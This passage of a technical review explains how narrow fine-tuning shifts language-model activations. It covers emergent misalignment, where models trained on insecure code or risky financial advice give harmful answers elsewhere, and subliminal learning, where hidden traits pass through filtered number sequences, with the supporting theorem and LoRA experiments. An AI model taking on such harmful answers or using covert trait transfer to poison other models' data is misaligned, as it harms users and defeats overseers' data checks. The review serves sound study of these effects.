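The common component therefore acts like a bias in the linear model, and the shift depends on the sum of the error signals. When the documents share a theme, their error signals probably share a direction and add up, but much of the sum cancels when the themes vary. This explanation is an inference from the linear rule. Minder and colleagues do not derive it, and they describe the underlying mechanism as unclear.

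*A balloon effect* (2026) supports this with a measurement in a related setting. In models trained to favour an animal, it traces the rise in the score of the animal's name to neurons in late layers. Between 91% and 99% of the rise came from the part of those neurons' activation that is the same at every position, so the weight change promotes the name in any text.

The size of the shift still depends on the input. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that training on the guessing game moved activations roughly three to five times as far on prompts about the game as on neutral prompts. In most of the image experiments, activations also changed more on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. Averaging over unrelated texts isolates the part of the change they share and shows little about the rest, so a model can have both a constant shift and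 feature distortion.

### Mixing in unrelated data

If the model shifts on all texts because no training text penalises it for doing so, adding other texts to the training data should reduce the shift. To illustrate the shift, suppose every text has an activation of 3 in a shared coordinate and 1 in a coordinate of its own. If a linear feature starts with zero weights and gradient descent raises its output to 1 on a baking text, its output on any unrelated text becomes 0.9.

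Now add unrelated texts to the training data, each with a target of 0, and train until the feature fits them all:

| Unrelated texts in training | Output on a new unrelated text |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.09 |

The weight on the shared coordinate shrinks, and the feature fits the baking text mainly through that text's own coordinate instead. One counterexample only halves the shift on new texts, because the feature can fit it partly through its own coordinate. With many different counterexamples, reducing the shared weight becomes the easier way to fit them all.

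Minder and colleagues added web text to 40,000 fine-tuning documents. Even one web text for every ten documents reduced the traces substantially. With equal amounts, the agent's average score no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. With two web texts per document, steered text resembled the fine-tuning data barely more than ordinary output did.

Mixing in web text also weakened learning of the intended facts. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text reduced the traces to the baseline, but it also made the model less inclined to treat the false claims as true. This weakening was much smaller in Qwen3 and Gemma 3. Training on fewer documents weakened learning similarly. The small example does not predict this effect, because its feature still fits the baking text exactly. A real model has limited training time, and some of its apparent belief in a false claim may be the shift itself.

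Mixing web text into the training data also means that results on web text no longer show how training changes the model on inputs unlike that data. The result does not establish that the model is unchanged on other inputs, such as computer code or a language that neither source contains.

### Emergent misalignment

In the examples so far, the shift is mainly in subject matter, but narrow fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on very different subjects. In emergent misalignment, reported by Betley and colleagues in 2025, a model trained on narrow, harmful data, such as insecure code, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

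*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives figures for Llama-3.3-70B after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. The last two rows show attempts to repair the model by steering it towards honesty, with a vector taken from the model before the harmful training:

| Model | Misaligned answers | Mean alignment score | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
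| Before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After fine-tuning | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| After fine-tuning, steered (StTP) | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| After fine-tuning, steered (StMP) | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |

Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Some attribute the change to a few directions in activation space that pretraining already created. Minder and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which features associated with a persona, or type of character, control emergent misalignment. If so, training on harmful advice would push the model towards a harmful character, because that one change makes all the training examples more likely. The reasoning is the same as for the baking documents, with a character in place of a subject.

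The steering results partly fit this account. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* concludes that the harmful training had not rotated the honesty direction, because the old honesty vector still worked after fine-tuning. But steering raised honesty well above its original level and more than half of the misaligned answers remained, so lost honesty can explain only part of the misalignment.

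Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, emphasise that the effect is uneven across questions. They compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found that the shifts on training prompts and on test questions overlapped moderately or strongly. Activations from before fine-tuning could also predict some of the variation in how harmful the later answers would be.

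Fine-tuning could shift the model in the same way on different questions even if only some of its answers change. The same shift can change the answer to one question and not to another if the original model was closer to a harmful answer on the first. This would also explain why the original model's activations have some predictive value, though Zhang and colleagues describe parts of that evidence as only potential signals.

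The readable traces don't resolve the question either. For the financial model, Minder and colleagues recovered mostly words about investing. Without asking any questions, their agent reliably detected harmful data or odd behaviour in three of the six models of this kind. Different parts of the activation difference may carry the subject and the misalignment, and the subject may be easier to read.

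### Subliminal learning

The cat model is stranger because its training data never mention cats. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A teacher model, instructed to love cats, continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes every answer that contains anything but numbers. A second copy of the same model, the student, trains on the remaining answers without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training.

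Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a simpler case, in which training has changed the teacher's weights and the student is trained directly to match the teacher's outputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the core of the proof. Let θ₀ be both networks' starting weights, and let Δ_T be the change in the teacher's weights from training. For some input x, let J be the matrix that gives the first-order effect of each weight on each output.

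1. The teacher's outputs on x now differ from the student's by about JΔ_T.
2. The student takes a gradient step to reduce half the squared difference. With learning rate η, its weights change by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T.
3. The inner product of the two changes is Δ_T·Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖².

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's update. If the teacher's outputs on x changed, the student moves partly along that update. This holds for any x, including number sequences and random noise. If Δ_T is one small gradient step on the teacher's own task, then to first order the student's loss on that task cannot rise, even though the student was never trained on it.

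Averaged over samples, the same holds for a student trained on words drawn from the teacher's predictions. Cross-entropy inserts a matrix between Jᵀ and J, but that matrix cannot make the product negative.

Suppose the teacher's update in a linear model with two weights is (1, 0). If the student imitates the teacher on the input (0.6, 0.8), their outputs differ by 0.6 and the student moves by η(0.36, 0.48). On the input (−0.6, 0.8), the difference is −0.6 and the student moves by η(0.36, −0.48). The second coordinates cancel and the first add up. Ordinary training on unrelated inputs can push a weight either way, but here the inner product between the input and the teacher's update appears in both the error and the step, so its sign doesn't affect the student's movement along that update.

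The effect also appears in small image networks. A teacher network learns to classify handwritten digits but has a few extra outputs that this training ignores. A student network is then trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise inputs. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), students trained this way classified 55% of digits correctly on average, with individual runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%.

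Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, express the transfer in terms of the tangent kernel of the shared features. The teacher's training on digits changes the extra outputs through this kernel, and the student's training on the extra outputs changes its digit scores through the same kernel in reverse. The number of extra outputs limits how many independent directions can transfer. They argue that noise works better than structured images because noise excites all directions of the features, while the images may barely overlap with the digits.

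### Where the theorem stops

The student must start from the same weights as the teacher did. If it starts from other weights, most of the difference between their outputs existed before the teacher was trained, so reducing that difference can move the student in the direction of the teacher's update or against it.

The outputs must also stay paired with their inputs. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within the teacher's answers, or paraphrasing its text, destroys the signal. The paper treats the teacher as essentially a random network and argues that a student can trace the outputs back to their cause only if it shares the teacher's internal structure. The theorem suggests a simpler reason. An altered answer is no longer the teacher's response to that input, so the inner product is no longer a square and can have either sign.

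The guarantee covers only one small step. Later steps start from different weights, where J has changed, and a teacher that has moved far no longer differs from the student by JΔ_T. Zhang and Chen found that as the teacher moved further from the starting point, students first did better, because the signal grew, and then did worse. In the digit experiment of *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, the cosine between the gradient for imitation and the gradient for classifying digits was positive in 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, so the gain came from a very slight agreement that recurred over many steps.

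The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the student acquires a hidden trait, because it concerns the teacher's whole update, which may include much besides the trait. Suppose the update is (2, 1) and only the second weight carries the trait. A student that imitates the teacher on the input (1, −1) moves by η(1, −1). This step has a positive inner product with (2, 1), as the theorem requires, but it moves the trait's weight in the opposite direction from the teacher's update.

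Zhang and Chen studied networks that classified both digits and clothing. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student to match only the teacher's digit scores on digit images. A narrow, fully connected student confused the two kinds of clothing 41% as often as its teacher. In convolutional networks, the student learned almost none of this behaviour.

### One vector, under the right prompt

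For language models, the theorem is at best an analogy. A teacher that only follows an instruction has not changed its weights, so there is no Δ_T. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the instruction acts like a vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector.

They measured the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with and without the instruction. As the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its activations shifted on average in a similar direction. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, students acquired almost none of the trait. When they restored the student's original activations along its learned direction, more than half of the trait disappeared. Students learned even random vectors from teachers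 steered with them, but their preferences changed only if the vector could also change the original model's preferences.

Nief and colleagues found that this effect depends heavily on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation, even though it looks like another constant shift. They used LoRA at several ranks to train Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves. The table shows the percentage of the trained model's answers that mention wolves when it is asked about favourite animals, with system prompts that identify it as either Qwen or ChatGPT.

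| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | ChatGPT | 16.8 | 18.8 | 19.9 | 15.5 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

At rank 8, the same student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under one prompt and 0.9% under the other. With mismatched prompts, the rates barely change with rank, so they probably reflect the model's ordinary preferences under each prompt. For the cat and eagle students, turning on the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect, and turning them off at that word alone removed it.

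The two findings are compatible. A question about animals is unlike the number sequences, but it follows the same system prompt as every training example, so the input as a whole is only partly unfamiliar. The student can therefore learn a shift that depends on that prompt and affects its answer to any question that follows. Much of the apparent reach of subliminal learning depends on this shared prompt.

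The effect also weakens under the conditions that the theorem describes best. Both groups found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. Blank and colleagues also found no effect with plain gradient descent, even in runs whose training loss was about as low as with Adam. They attribute this to a few LoRA weights whose very large gradients dominate the plain gradient steps, masking the small, consistent movement towards the teacher's vector. Adam's scaling limits the updates to those weights. They cite concurrent work that did obtain the effect with carefully tuned plain gradient descent, but they could not reproduce that result.
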